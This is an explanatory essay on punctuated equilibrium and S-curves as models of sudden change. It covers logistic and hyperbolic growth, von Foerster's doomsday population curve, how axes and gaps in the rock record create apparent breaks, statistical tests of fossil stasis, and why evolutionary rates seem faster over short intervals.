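# Punctuated Equilibrium, S-Curves and Sudden Shifts in Historical Trends

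## Two pictures of sudden change, and how a graph can create one

Punctuated equilibrium and the S-curve are two models of how things change over long periods. In punctuated equilibrium, which comes from the study of fossils, species stay much the same for most of their existence, and most change happens in short bursts. The S-curve comes from the study of populations, where growth speeds up for a while, then slows and stops. Writers have since applied both models to economies, to technologies such as solar power and, lately, to artificial intelligence. They usually use one or the other when a series has recently risen sharply and they want to predict what it will do next.

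World population fits either picture. It grew slowly for most of recorded history and stood at roughly 3 billion in 1960. It has since passed 8 billion, as Gibbs (2026) notes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. This growth could be a long near-standstill followed by an explosion, or the slow start and steep middle of an S whose flat top is still to come. United Nations demographers do expect a flat top. Their 2024 projections, summarized in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, with a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

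### Long stability, short bursts

In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued against a view they named phyletic gradualism, in which a whole species changes slowly and evenly into another. If gradualism were right, good rock sequences should contain long chains of intermediate forms. Such chains are rare, and palaeontologists since Darwin had blamed the gaps on an imperfect fossil record.

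Eldredge and Gould proposed that many of the gaps are real. By then most biologists thought that a new species forms when a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its parent species' range, and that it forms quickly by geological standards. Fossils from anywhere else would show the old species fluctuating around an average through successive layers until the new one arrived from where it had formed, with its distinctive features already in place. This fluctuation without net change is called stasis, and in their theory it is the normal condition of a species.

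Used for forecasting, the theory predicts no change by default. A burst should end soon, in a new stable state. The next burst will come when some population happens to split off, and the ancestor's earlier drift doesn't help predict what the new species will look like. The old species may also survive alongside the new one, but people tend to leave this out when they apply the theory to a series like national income, which has no branches.

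Eldredge and Gould called their theory a "picture", meaning one of several ways of seeing that "render the same facts in different ways". They admitted that it was as much a preconception as gradualism, and they did not think fossils alone could show which was better. They preferred theirs because it agreed with what biologists had learned from living species.

### Growth toward a limit

The S-curve is more than a century older. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) traces it to Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer turned statistician, who knew that a population growing by a fixed percentage must eventually reach impossible numbers. Quetelet asked a pupil, the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, to investigate. In 1838 Verhulst published a short note comparing a new curve with the populations of France, Belgium, Essex and Russia. He named the curve "logistic"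 in 1845, without explaining why.

Verhulst's idea was that growth depends both on how many people there already are and on how much room remains. In modern notation, with N for the population, t for time, r for the growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K for the upper limit:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the number added per unit of time. The bracket on the right is the share of K still unused, and the percentage growth rate falls as it shrinks. When N is 1% of K, the bracket equals 0.99, so something with an r of 2% a year grows at 1.98%, which is hard to tell from unlimited growth. The rate is still 1.8% at 10% of K, but it falls to 1% at half of K and 0.2% at 90%.

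The percentage growth rate falls from the start, but the absolute increase, rN(1 − N/K), first rises and then falls. It is small at both ends because N is small at first and 1 − N/K is small later. It is largest at N = K/2, the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten.

To solve the equation, look at the ratio of what is full to what is free, N/(K − N). The equation implies that this ratio grows at the constant rate r for ever. Turning that back into a formula for N gives

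N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. The curve is symmetric around that date. With an r of 2%, it takes about 230 years to climb from 1% of the limit to half of it, and another 230 to get from half to 99%. Other S-curves are lopsided. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative, has its inflection point at about 37% of the upper limit.

Someone who believes that a series follows a single logistic curve and has just passed its inflection point expects it to grow as much again as it already has, more and more slowly, and then level off without a second burst. Punctuated equilibrium also has a flat stretch after the steep one, so the two models can agree about the near future. They differ on how the steep stretch ends (through a built-in slowdown in the logistic model, or with the end of a particular event in punctuated equilibrium) and on whether another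 burst will follow.

An S-curve forecast is weakest in its estimate of K, the upper limit. Verhulst drew the curve through Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 and got an upper limit of 6.6 million, but Cramer notes that the country had 10.2 million people by 2003. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is general, because early data reveal a lot about the growth rate, r, and very little about K.

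### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Without the bracket, the logistic equation becomes dN/dt = rN, which describes exponential growth, or growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. The doubling time is fixed, so something growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, whether it has just started or has been growing for centuries.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because the percentage rate rises with the level reached. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to N, so dN/dt = aN², where a is a small constant. Then 1/N falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero on a definite date T, when N becomes infinite. The solution is N = 1/(a(T − t)), and the doubling time is always half of the time left until T. Something now growing at 2% a year will double in 35 years if its growth is exponential. If its growth follows this simplest hyperbolic form,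 it will double in 25 years, and the formula gives infinity after 50.

A hyperbolic formula must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity, but it can still describe the past well. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in *Science* a curve of almost exactly this kind, fitted to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. It reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. According to the biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs interviewed, the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. But the curve did imply ever-shorter doubling times. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that on this curve it would have been doubling every five years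 by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

### The same series on two axes

Equal distances represent equal amounts on an ordinary axis but equal multiples on a logarithmic one, where the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth makes a straight line because it multiplies by the same factor every year. Hyperbolic growth bends upward, and a logistic curve starts almost straight and then bends downward.

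The choice of axis matters a great deal for long series. Something that starts at 1 and grows by a steady 2% a year will be about 20,000 times as large after 500 years. The table gives its value every hundred years and its height on two charts, each 20 centimetres tall.

| Year | Value | Height, ordinary axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 mm | 0 cm |
| 100 | 7.2 | 0.07 mm | 4 cm |
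| 200 | 52 | 0.5 mm | 8 cm |
| 300 | 380 | 4 mm | 12 cm |
| 400 | 2,755 | 2.8 cm | 16 cm |
| 500 | 19,956 | 20 cm | 20 cm |

On the ordinary axis, the line looks flat for three centuries, rises slightly in the fourth, and then climbs almost vertically. The quantity doubles every 35 years, so half of the total rise comes in the last 35 years. Almost anyone who saw this chart without the numbers would ask what happened around year 400.

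The growth rate never changed, so the line is straight on a logarithmic axis. If the chart stopped at year 300 and someone rescaled it to fill the page, the line would again stay near the bottom and then rise steeply, with half of the rise in the 35 years before year 300. People living in year 300 could have looked at their own chart and concluded that they were living through a unique explosion, and so could people in year 400. On an ordinary axis, steady exponential growth over a long period appears to surge near the end of the chart, whichever year the chart ends.

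The ordinary chart still suits questions about absolute amounts, such as how much coal a country will need or how many people there will be to feed. Half of the growth did come in the last 35 years. But it is a mistake to read the bend in that chart as a sign that the process changed.

### Four choices that can create or hide a break

The axis is one of four choices that can make a break appear or disappear.

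- **Axis:** an ordinary axis turns steady growth into a late explosion, while a logarithmic one can make a real surge look minor, since a doubling within a single year would take up only 1.4 centimetres of the 20-centimetre chart above.
- **Time resolution:** a change that took many generations looks instantaneous if the dating is coarse, as Eldredge and Gould say of the spread of one trilobite, and a boom and bust inside one century vanish from a series with one point per century.
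- **Measure:** in a Bermudan land snail that Gould studied, one measurement of the shell's opening rises smoothly across three successive forms while a growth ratio moves against the overall trend within two of them, so the choice of measurement decides whether the forms look like one gradual line.
- **Window:** a logistic series that stops well before its inflection point looks exponential, and a series that starts just before a boom leaves out the quiet past that would make the boom stand out.

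An apparent break is an artefact of scale if it disappears under another reasonable choice of measure and window. The choice has to be reasonable because, with enough freedom to pick both, one could make almost any break disappear.

### Trend breaks and regime changes

Even a trend break that survives all this may not be a regime change. A trend break is a date at which the level or slope of a fitted trend changes, and a computer can find one from the data alone. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates the numbers, so showing one also requires an argument about causes.

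A fitted trend can easily show a break where the underlying process never changed. If we fit two separate straight lines to the 2% series on its ordinary axis by least squares, leaving the date of the switch free, the best date falls about 90 years before the end. If we move the whole 500-year window forward by a century, the break also moves forward by a century and again falls about 90 years before the end. A logistic curve produces the same kind of false break on a logarithmic axis, where two straight lines fit it better than one even though r and K stay fixed. Eldredge and Gould made a related complaint about their own field, that calling a gap between fossils a "break" already assumes something continuous for it to interrupt.

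The opposite can also happen, when a process changes but the change takes decades to appear in the series. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, Shendruk writes, just as von Foerster's paper came out, and birth rates began to fall. Yet the formula still gave fairly good totals through the 1980s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Because a total includes all earlier growth, a lower growth rate takes time to produce a visible gap. Someone looking for the break in the totals would have dated it about a generation late.

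Whether the fall in births was a regime change depends on the model. It was one under von Foerster's formula, which cannot account for it. Cohen concluded that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. A single logistic curve includes a slowdown, but its percentage growth rate only ever falls, so it cannot explain the centuries before the 1960s, when that rate was rising. A model with separate death and birth rates, in which deaths fall first and births follow a few decades later, could produce the rise and the slowdown as two stages of one process. Choosing between these accounts requires data on births and deaths, because many combinations of the two can produce the same total population.

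## Fossil species: long stability and short bursts

Fossils pose much the same problem as population totals. A jump in a species' shape between two rock layers looks the same whether the species changed in a burst or changed slowly during a period that left no fossils. Eldredge and Gould therefore started with an account of how new species form, based on living species, worked out what it would leave behind in sediment, and then checked whether the fossil record looks like that.

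### Mayr's model and the gaps it predicts

The account, called allopatric speciation from the Greek for "other" and "homeland", came largely from the biologist Ernst Mayr. It explains why a small population cut off at the edge of a species' range can change so fast. Conditions there are unlike those most of the species lives in, so selection is strong, and a new trait can spread quickly through a small population. If the separation lasts, the population evolves differences that prevent it from interbreeding with its parent species, so the two stay distinct even if they meet again.

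Because a new species forms quickly and in a small area, fossils of the transition are rarely found. At sites outside that area, the sharp break in the fossil record marks when the new species arrived, which may be long after it formed.

Mayr's model also makes predictions that contradict gradualism. A new species is likely to differ most from its parent when it first appears, whereas species that diverged slowly should look almost alike at first and less alike in higher rock layers. Samples from different places should vary more than samples from different levels at one place. If the parent species drifts in some direction, that drift should be unrelated to the descendant's features, which are adaptations to conditions at one edge of the parent's range.

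The model also needed a reason why the parent species did not change. The usual answer was that interbreeding between local populations blends away their differences, but by 1972 several biologists had argued that in most species these populations interbreed too little for that. Eldredge and Gould proposed instead that a species is a self-stabilizing system, with genes and growth buffered against change. In their view, what Mayr called a "genetic revolution" could overcome this buffering only in a small, isolated population under strong selection.

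Biologists have mostly dropped this mechanism. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021), experimenters have repeatedly bred species from as few as two individuals and have never seen even the beginning of a barrier to interbreeding. This matters because Eldredge and Gould had argued for their theory over gradualism on the grounds that it agreed with the biology of living species. Ordinary selection can still change a small population quickly, so the pattern could be real without the genetic revolution, but the case for it has to rest much more on the fossils.

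### Trilobites and land snails

Eldredge's example was the trilobite *Phacops rana*, which lived about 390 million years ago in the seas that covered much of North America. The lenses of its eyes are arranged in vertical rows called files, and an animal reached its full number of files early in life. In the rocks of the shallow interior sea, the trilobites have 18 files, then 17, then 15, with no intermediate forms. A gradualist would assume that the three forms changed gradually from one to the next and attribute the gaps to missing rock layers.

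The intermediates were found further east, in New York. One early sample there is mixed: some animals have all 18 files, some have a stunted first file, and a few lack it altogether. All the later trilobites from New York and the neighbouring Appalachian states have 17 or fewer. In the interior, animals with 18 files survived until the sea withdrew from the continent. They then apparently died out, and the 17-file form replaced them. A second mixed sample, also from New York, dates from just before the 15-file form spread across the interior.

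For a while, the 17-file form lived in the east and the 18-file form in the west. This overlap is the strongest part of the evidence, because missing layers can hide a slow transformation but can't explain why the old and new forms lived at the same time. The example is weaker evidence about the origin of species, because Eldredge and Gould thought the forms had probably not become fully separate species. They argued that the pattern was the same whether the forms were called species or subspecies.

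Gould's example was a land snail, *Poecilozonites bermudensis*, from the last 300,000 years in Bermuda. The main form had an eastern and a western stock with different colour bands. The two stocks changed back and forth together with the ice ages and never diverged. Gould argued that on four occasions a population split off in which the adults kept the pale, wide shell of a young snail. Two of these populations lived at the same time, one in the east and one in the west, and each had the colour bands of its neighbours, which is good evidence that they arose separately. Gould estimated that one population lived within an area no more than 200 metres across. The case for the fourth split is based on where and when the shells occur, because the shells themselves offer little evidence for it.

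Eldredge and Gould said that they had chosen these cases from their own work. They also discussed some well-known older examples of gradualism. Since 1922, palaeontologists had cited the oyster *Gryphaea* because the number of whorls in its shell seemed to increase steadily. Anthony Hallam re-examined it around 1960 and found no progressive change within the same layers, and Gould confirmed this. But Eldredge and Gould conceded in their 1972 paper that there was little hard evidence for either side, and a few good examples can't show what most species do.

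### How long a burst can last

In their second joint paper, published in 1977, Eldredge and Gould called the formation of a species "geologically instantaneous, even if tolerably continuous in ecological time". The abstract gives no length in years, but if a species lasted 5 million years and took 50,000 years to form, for example, its formation would take up 1% of its existence. A geologist with one sample per 100,000 years would probably miss it. With one generation per year, the animal could double in size over those 50,000 years by growing an average of 0.0014% per generation, which no field biologist would notice.

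Many critics concluded that the theory was ordinary gradual evolution at varying speed. They were partly right, and the dispute was partly over the word "gradualism". Brandeis University's *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* distinguishes two meanings. Darwin meant that evolution proceeds by small steps, and said little about how quickly. Others mean that it proceeds at a steady pace. Eldredge and Gould rejected only the steady pace, and their theory needs no giant mutations or other special mechanism. Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist, holds a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees*, where he attributes the bursts to periods of extremely rapid adaptation. Gould later made larger claims for the theory. *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* recounts that he began tying it to a broad critique of explaining traits as adaptations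 only after 1977, though he had favoured such explanations in 1972.

Gould and Eldredge replied that the long stability, or stasis, is the real finding. If evolution only varied in speed, there would be no particular reason for a species to show no net change for millions of years. Palaeontologists had long seen such species, but because they were looking for evolution, they treated them as an absence of results. The 1977 paper urged them to treat stasis as data and to record the pattern for every species in a fauna, including those that did not change. Eldredge (2024), in *Reflections on punctuated equilibria*, explains that stasis never meant "absolutely rigid non-change". Populations varied from place to place, but late samples of a species tended to look very much like the earliest ones.

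The long stability of fossil species is hard to explain because living populations have plenty of genetic variation, often experience strong selection, and can change noticeably within decades. Biologists call this contrast the paradox of stasis. Eldredge argues that the populations of a widespread species adapt to different local conditions, so their changes tend to cancel out. When the climate shifts, the species as a whole usually follows its habitat to a new place rather than staying and adapting.

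Over tens of millions of years, groups of related species often show smooth trends, such as increasing size. Eldredge and Gould thought that such a trend could be made up of steps between species that each hardly change, if species further along in one direction survive longer or split more often. In their 1977 paper, they argued that the brains of human ancestors grew larger in this way, because some nearly static species did better than others.

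### Stasis, random walk and trend as rival models

For about thirty years, reviewers read much the same case studies, yet some found punctuated equilibrium dominant and others found it rare. They were tallying verbal descriptions, and nobody had defined exactly how much a trait could fluctuate and still count as static.

From about 2006, palaeontologists settled this by writing each pattern as a statistical model. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the average values of a trait, such as shell width, in successive samples. Let e be a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn afresh each time.

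- **Stasis:** xᵢ = θ + e, so every sample varies around the same fixed value θ.
- **Random walk:** xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + e, so each sample starts from the last one and steps up or down at random.
- **Directional trend:** xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + μ + e, which is a random walk whose steps average μ instead of zero.

The models' predictions diverge over time. With σ = 1 and μ = 0.5, after 100 steps a trait in stasis is typically about 1.4 units from where it began, a random walk about 10, and a trend about 50, give or take 10. After only four steps, the distances are typically 1.4 for stasis, 2 for a random walk, and 2, give or take 2, for a trend, so the models are hard to tell apart in a short series.

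The random walk was the important addition because it matches neither side of the 1972 debate. It isn't a trend, since it has no preferred direction, but it can end up far from its starting point without any burst. A single random walk can also look convincingly like a trend by chance.

To compare the models, researchers calculate L, the highest probability that each can give to the observed data, and then the Akaike information criterion:

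AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. The first term penalises models with more adjustable quantities. A trend always fits at least as well as a random walk, because a random walk is a trend with μ = 0. But the trend has one more adjustable quantity, so it scores better only if it raises ln L by more than 1. Palaeontologists use a version with an extra correction for short series, and they convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that measure the relative support for each model.

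Bursts can also be modelled. In *Gradual or pulsed evolution* (2008), Gene Hunt, a palaeontologist at the Smithsonian, compared punctuated explanations with the alternatives for several well-known cases. For one of them, the best model was a single sudden increase followed by a random walk. In 2015, Hunt, Melanie Hopkins and Scott Lidgard published a study applying such models to 709 series, each following one trait through one unbranched lineage. A year later, the evolutionary biologist Kjetil Voje published a similar study of 450 series.

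| Best-fitting model | Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard (709 series) | Voje (450 series) |
|---|---|---|
| Stasis throughout | 38% | 34% |
| Directional trend | 9% | 12% |
| Random walk or a more complex model | 53% | 54% |

The two collections overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, both give little support to gradualism in the sense that Eldredge and Gould attacked. The true share of lineages with trends is probably even lower, because palaeontologists are more likely to measure and publish a lineage that seems to be changing in one direction.

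Stasis has more support, but it isn't the rule. In 63% of the 709 series, the best-fitting model includes stasis over some or all of the span, for example two static periods with a jump between them. In nearly half of the series that fit stasis best, errors from measuring a limited number of fossils could explain all the variation, so there may have been no real change. Eldredge and Gould had said in 1977 that most species either don't change appreciably or fluctuate mildly, but fewer than half of the series fit uniform stasis best.

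Stasis is also less often the best-fitting model in fossil series that cover more time. If species stayed the same from origin to extinction, the length of the series shouldn't matter. The result suggests that some stasis depends on the length of time sampled, much as measured rates of evolution do. A trait can stay within narrow bounds for several hundred thousand years and still move outside them over a few million.

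Lieberman and Strotz, who defend the theory, argue in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023* that the few studies that challenge it most are those that have changed the definition of stasis most. They have a point about lineages that look like random walks. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review, notes that these mostly change at rates between those of a true random walk and stasis, and closer to stasis. A trait that wanders a short distance does not meet the statistical definition of stasis, but Eldredge and Gould might well have called it mild fluctuation. Even so, the two compilations do not support the claim that most lineages are static if "static" means that change never accumulates.

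Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard also simulated a trait that followed a long-term temperature record, as it might if the best body form depended on climate. When they classified the simulated series as they had the real ones, the shares of stasis, random walk, trend and the other modes were very close to those of the real fossils. A single process, in which traits track a changing environment, could therefore produce stasis in one period and a jump or a trend in another, so the different modes in the table need not mean that lineages follow different rules.

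### What gaps in the rock do

A section of rock typically preserves between 3% and 30% of the time it spans. Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, simulated how the missing time affects a fossil series. They modelled two tropical limestone platforms with different sea-level histories. When the sea falls and leaves part of a platform dry, sediment stops collecting there and a gap forms. They then let traits evolve by stasis, random walk or trend, sampled the rock at every metre, and dated the samples as if sediment had built up at a constant rate, which most real studies also assume.

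The total amount of missing time mattered less than the longest single gap. The researchers compared two sites, one on each platform, that preserved almost the same proportion of time. At the first, a few very long gaps made steady trends appear to jump suddenly. At the second, where the gaps were frequent and short, the same trends survived almost intact. The simulated trend moved 5 units per million years, so two samples 10,000 years apart would differ by 0.05 units on average, while two on either side of a 500,000-year gap would differ by 2.5. Anyone who assumed that equal thicknesses of rock represented equal times would see a burst of evolution fifty times the normal size.

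Gaps in the rock record don't distort stasis, because a stable trait looks the same before and after a gap. They can make gradual change look like a sudden burst, but they can't make a trend look like stasis. The evidence for bursts is therefore less reliable than the evidence for stability.

Gaps affected the statistical tests less than they affected judgements by eye. The tests gave each model much the same support with or without gaps, and usually identified a trend as a trend even when it looked jumpy. But they compared only stasis, random walk and trend, and none of these models includes a jump. In a comparison that allows jumps, such as the 709-series study, a gap could still be mistaken for a burst, and Hohmann and colleagues conclude that gaps do favour punctuated models. They suggest checking where the jumps fall, because false jumps should line up with gaps or falls in sea level,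 and there is no reason to expect this of real ones.

In their simulations, series in stasis with fewer than about ten samples tended to look like random walks even when they had no gaps, and those with 15 gave mixed results. The real series that Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard compiled had a median of 14 samples, so some of the random walks in the table above are probably stasis. An earlier simulation study by Bjarte Hannisdal found the opposite error. When each sample contains only a few specimens, measurement noise makes any kind of evolution look like stasis. Nobody has worked out which error is larger across the compiled series.

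Uneven sediment has undermined at least one famous result. In the 1980s, Björn Malmgren and two colleagues reported that a lineage of foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms with shells, had evolved much faster during one interval of 0.6 million years. They proposed that such "punctuated gradualism" might be common. Norman MacLeod later revised the dates and found that the fast interval coincided with unusually thin deposits, in which a little rock represents a long time. With the new dates, the change appeared gradual. Hunt then fitted models to the same lineage, *Globorotalia*, and favored two periods of stasis separated by a period of faster but undirected change.

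### Does change come when lineages split?

The compilations follow unbranched lineages, so they don't test the theory's other claim, that most change happens when lineages split. That claim was appealing partly because, if species don't change once formed, the differences between them must arise as they form. But more than half of the series don't show uniform stasis, which makes this argument much weaker. Closely related species are also often so alike that a split can't always involve much visible change.

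The argument also risks being circular, because palaeontologists recognize most fossil species by their shape. If an unbranched lineage changes quickly, they may give its later members a new name, and the change will then appear to coincide with the birth of a species. To avoid this, researchers can require that the old species survive alongside the new one, which proves that a split took place. Eldredge recalls that he and Gould originally required this overlap too, and the trilobites meet this requirement. Researchers can also measure features other than those that define the species.

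Even if splitting and change are linked, splitting may not cause the change. The biologist Douglas Futuyma suggested in 1987 that local populations adapt all the time, but that interbreeding or local extinction soon erases these changes. A population that becomes a separate species keeps them. Fossils would then show bursts of change at speciation even though evolution was no faster than usual.

Many palaeontologists regarded a study of *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans (tiny sea animals that live in colonies), as the best test of punctuated equilibrium. Beginning in 1986, Alan Cheetham and colleagues placed well-sampled fossil sequences on a family tree to compare change within species with change between them. They also showed that the species they recognized by shape matched genetic differences. They found only small fluctuations within species and much larger differences between them,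 as the theory predicts.

In 2020 Voje's team at the University of Oslo reanalysed the data and found that the bursts depended on how researchers filled in missing measurements and combined traits measured on a scale with traits sorted into categories. The theory therefore loses its strongest single case until someone settles which choices are right, though the reanalysis doesn't show that *Metrarabdotos* evolved gradually.

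In 2013 Hunt tried the same approach on *Poseidonamicus*, a genus of deep-sea ostracods, which are small crustaceans with hinged shells. He measured 51 populations from 14 lineages, using ten points on the shell that had little to do with how specialists tell the species apart. In his model, traits evolved within each lineage and also changed in an instantaneous pulse at every split. He used it mainly to estimate how much of each species' total change came from the pulse.

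The estimated share of change that happened at splits depended on the trait. It was nearly all of the change for the combination of measurements that varied most, almost none for the next combination, and about half for body size. But for everything except the first combination, the confidence limits ran from nearly 0% to almost 100%, so the data couldn't answer the question for most traits, even though few fossil groups have records this good.

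Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, took a different route that needs no layer-by-layer record. Biologists usually estimate the change along a branch of a family tree as a rate multiplied by a length of time. The new method adds a "spike", an amount of change that comes all at once when the branch begins:

change on a branch = (average rate × the branch's own relative rate × time) + spike

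A very short branch of an evolutionary tree should show almost no change if all change is gradual, but even the shortest branch can show a lot if some of the change happens at the split.

Extinct relatives complicate this, because when a lineage split and one side died out without leaving data, the surviving side would still have had its spike. Douglas and colleagues call these hidden splits "stubs" and estimate their number from the rates at which lineages split, die out and enter the data. A branch with three stubs gets four spikes, one for each stub and one for the visible split at its start. The program starts with even odds on models with and without spikes, and the team favors one only if its probability reaches at least 91%.

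The method was cautious when tested on artificial data with a known history. With 500 characters per lineage, such as letters of a genetic sequence, it picked the right model in 150 of 200 trials and left the other 50 undecided. With 20 characters, it reached a decision in only 13 of 200. It never picked the wrong model in these trials, and it rarely did when deliberately given bad starting assumptions.

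Of 11 standard genetic datasets, five supported spikes, three rejected them and three were inconclusive. In the five that supported them, spikes accounted for between 9% and 66% of all change. The team then tested three cases it had chosen itself, and in all three the model with spikes was favored with an estimated probability of 1.

The most extreme case was the cephalopods, the group that includes squid, octopuses and nautiluses. From 153 traits in 27 living species and 52 fossils, the method attributed 99% of change to splits. An average of 6.9 traits changed at each split, while gradual evolution would have changed only 1.7 traits in 500 million years. The share at splits was 27% for a family of ancient enzymes that help build proteins in every living cell, and 24% for the Indo-European languages, where the data were groups of words with a common origin. The average spike in the languages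 was only about one change per 800 word groups, but there were enough hidden splits for the spikes to add up. Allowing for the spikes hardly changed the estimated origin of the language family, which stayed at roughly 6000 BCE.

In a model this flexible, a large spike and a fast rate can explain the same change, so the division between them might be arbitrary. But Douglas and colleagues found only weak trade-offs between the two, with a correlation no stronger than −0.17. They identify two other problems with the 99% figure. First, traits that depend on each other change together, and the method can count this as a burst. When an animal loses its shell, for example, every trait that describes the shell goes with it. Second, the method inferred a large burst in the lineage of the living nautilus, although the animal looks the same as its ancient fossil relative. That lineage is long and poorly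 sampled, so the model added hidden splits and gave each one a spike. Where data are sparse, some of the bursts therefore come from the model's assumption that splits bring bursts.

The cephalopod traits also include shell shapes, tentacles and fins, the sort of features specialists use to tell species apart, so the old worry about circularity applies here too. The method uses samples of each species from one or a few moments and doesn't follow a species through successive layers, so it can't confirm stasis as the fossil series can.

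The enzymes and languages raise a different objection, because they are not species. *Approaches to Macroevolution* argues that "punctuated equilibrium" has become a blanket term for sudden change in anything from biology to education policy, and that it should return to its original meaning, a pattern of change in species over geological time. Pennell, in a dissertation at the University of Idaho, goes further, arguing that the theory combines four separate ideas and causes more confusion than progress. The result for languages supports one of those ideas, that change clusters around splits, but it is not evidence of long stability between splits, since about three quarters of the change in the languages was gradual.

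Hunt told Quanta Magazine that his main reservation about the 2025 study is its small number of cases. The team tried its method on just over a dozen datasets, and he thinks palaeontology alone probably has hundreds of suitable ones.

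## Evolution that seems faster over shorter intervals

A species in stasis fluctuates with little net change, so how fast it seems to evolve depends on the interval over which it is measured. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich collected rates of evolution from sources ranging from fossils to laboratory experiments, over intervals that differed by seven orders of magnitude, and plotted each rate against its interval. The shorter the interval, the faster evolution appeared to be. Biologists have since found the same inverse relation in rates of DNA change and in the rates at which groups of organisms produce new species (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021, *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*).

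Some biologists took this as a sign that evolution works differently over short and long periods, because the rates in living populations are far too high to fit the fossil record. *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) illustrates the mismatch with mammal body weights. The smallest mammals weigh about 3 grams and the largest about 100 tonnes, a range of roughly 100 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the normal spread of weights within a species. Changes of 0.1 standard deviations in a single generation are common. At that rate, a lineage that always grew could go from the smallest size to the largest in about 1,000 generations, and lineages that changed direction at random would fill the whole range in about 65,000. Modern groups of mammals have had some 10 million generations. Either something holds evolution back over long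 periods, or its long-term course depends on something other than change within populations, such as some species surviving longer than others.

### Change divided by time

A rate of evolution is an amount of change, d, divided by the time it took, t. On logarithmic axes, the division becomes a subtraction:

log(d/t) = log d − log t

The rate is the change d divided by the interval t, so its logarithm is log d − log t, and a log-log plot of rate against interval has log t on both axes. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the length of the interval, the points fall along a line with a slope of −1. More generally, if d is proportional to t^b, the slope is b − 1. The slope is zero only when b = 1, which means that change accumulates at a steady pace. Rates rise with the interval only if b is greater than 1, which means that change keeps accelerating.

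For a random walk, b is 1/2, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. Suppose a trait that follows a random walk typically changes by 1 unit in a year. After 100 years it will typically have moved 10 units, or 0.1 units per year. After 10,000 years it will typically have moved 100 units, or 0.01 units per year. The rate is ten times as high over the shorter interval, although the process never changed. The table compares this random walk with a steady trend and with stasis, both set to produce the same change over 100 years.

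| Process | Change over 100 years | Change over 10,000 years | Rate per year over 100 years | Rate per year over 10,000 years | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random walk | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −1/2 |
| Stasis | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −1 |

Gingerich compared these slopes with those from a breeding experiment that the geneticist D. S. Falconer published in 1973. For 23 generations, Falconer bred six lines of mice for large size, six for small size, and six without selection. The slopes were −0.24 for the large lines and −0.15 for the small ones, close to the zero expected of a steady trend. The unselected lines had a slope of −0.84. When Gingerich pooled rates from many fossil studies, he got −1.02, almost exactly the value for stasis. In *Three modes of evolution?*, Hansen (2024) interprets this to mean that fossil species change as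 much over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand.

Gould had objected to Gingerich's plot in 1984, calling it a "psychological and mathematical artifact". Part of his argument was that palaeontologists treat two forms as ancestor and descendant only if the forms look alike, so very large changes never enter the data. Nobody reports changes too small to notice, so those are missing too.

These two limits are enough to make evolution seem faster over shorter intervals. Rates of evolution are usually measured in darwins, and one darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.7 per million years. Suppose researchers record only changes between 5% and a tripling in size. Then the slowest rate they could record over a decade would be about 4,900 darwins, and the fastest over 10 million years would be about 0.11 darwins.

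### Measurement error and shuffled data

Errors of measurement have a similar effect. If someone can measure a bone to within 1%, the error is as large when two samples are 100 years apart as when they are a million years apart. Divided by time, it looks like a rate of 100 darwins in the first case and 0.01 in the second. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, built this into an equation:

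rate = h/t + mt + b

The term h/t represents a constant error spread over the interval t, b is a constant underlying rate, and m lets that rate rise or fall steadily with the interval. They fitted the equation to five datasets covering DNA, body size, the origin of species and recent extinctions. In all five, the best fit had a positive h, and at short intervals the error term made up most of the rate. As a control, they simulated 25,000 family trees in which new species arose at a constant rate and every count was exact, and the steep curve did not appear.

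O'Meara and Beaulieu then broke any link between change and time. In each dataset they shuffled the amounts of change at random and divided them by the unshuffled intervals, so the change in water fleas over one summer might be divided by the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. They fitted their equation to the shuffled data and used the result to predict the real rates. For the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations of body size, the equation explained 86.9% of the variation in the real rates when fitted to the real data and 85.6% on average when fitted to shuffled data. For DNA, it explained substantially less when fitted to shuffled data than when fitted to the real data.

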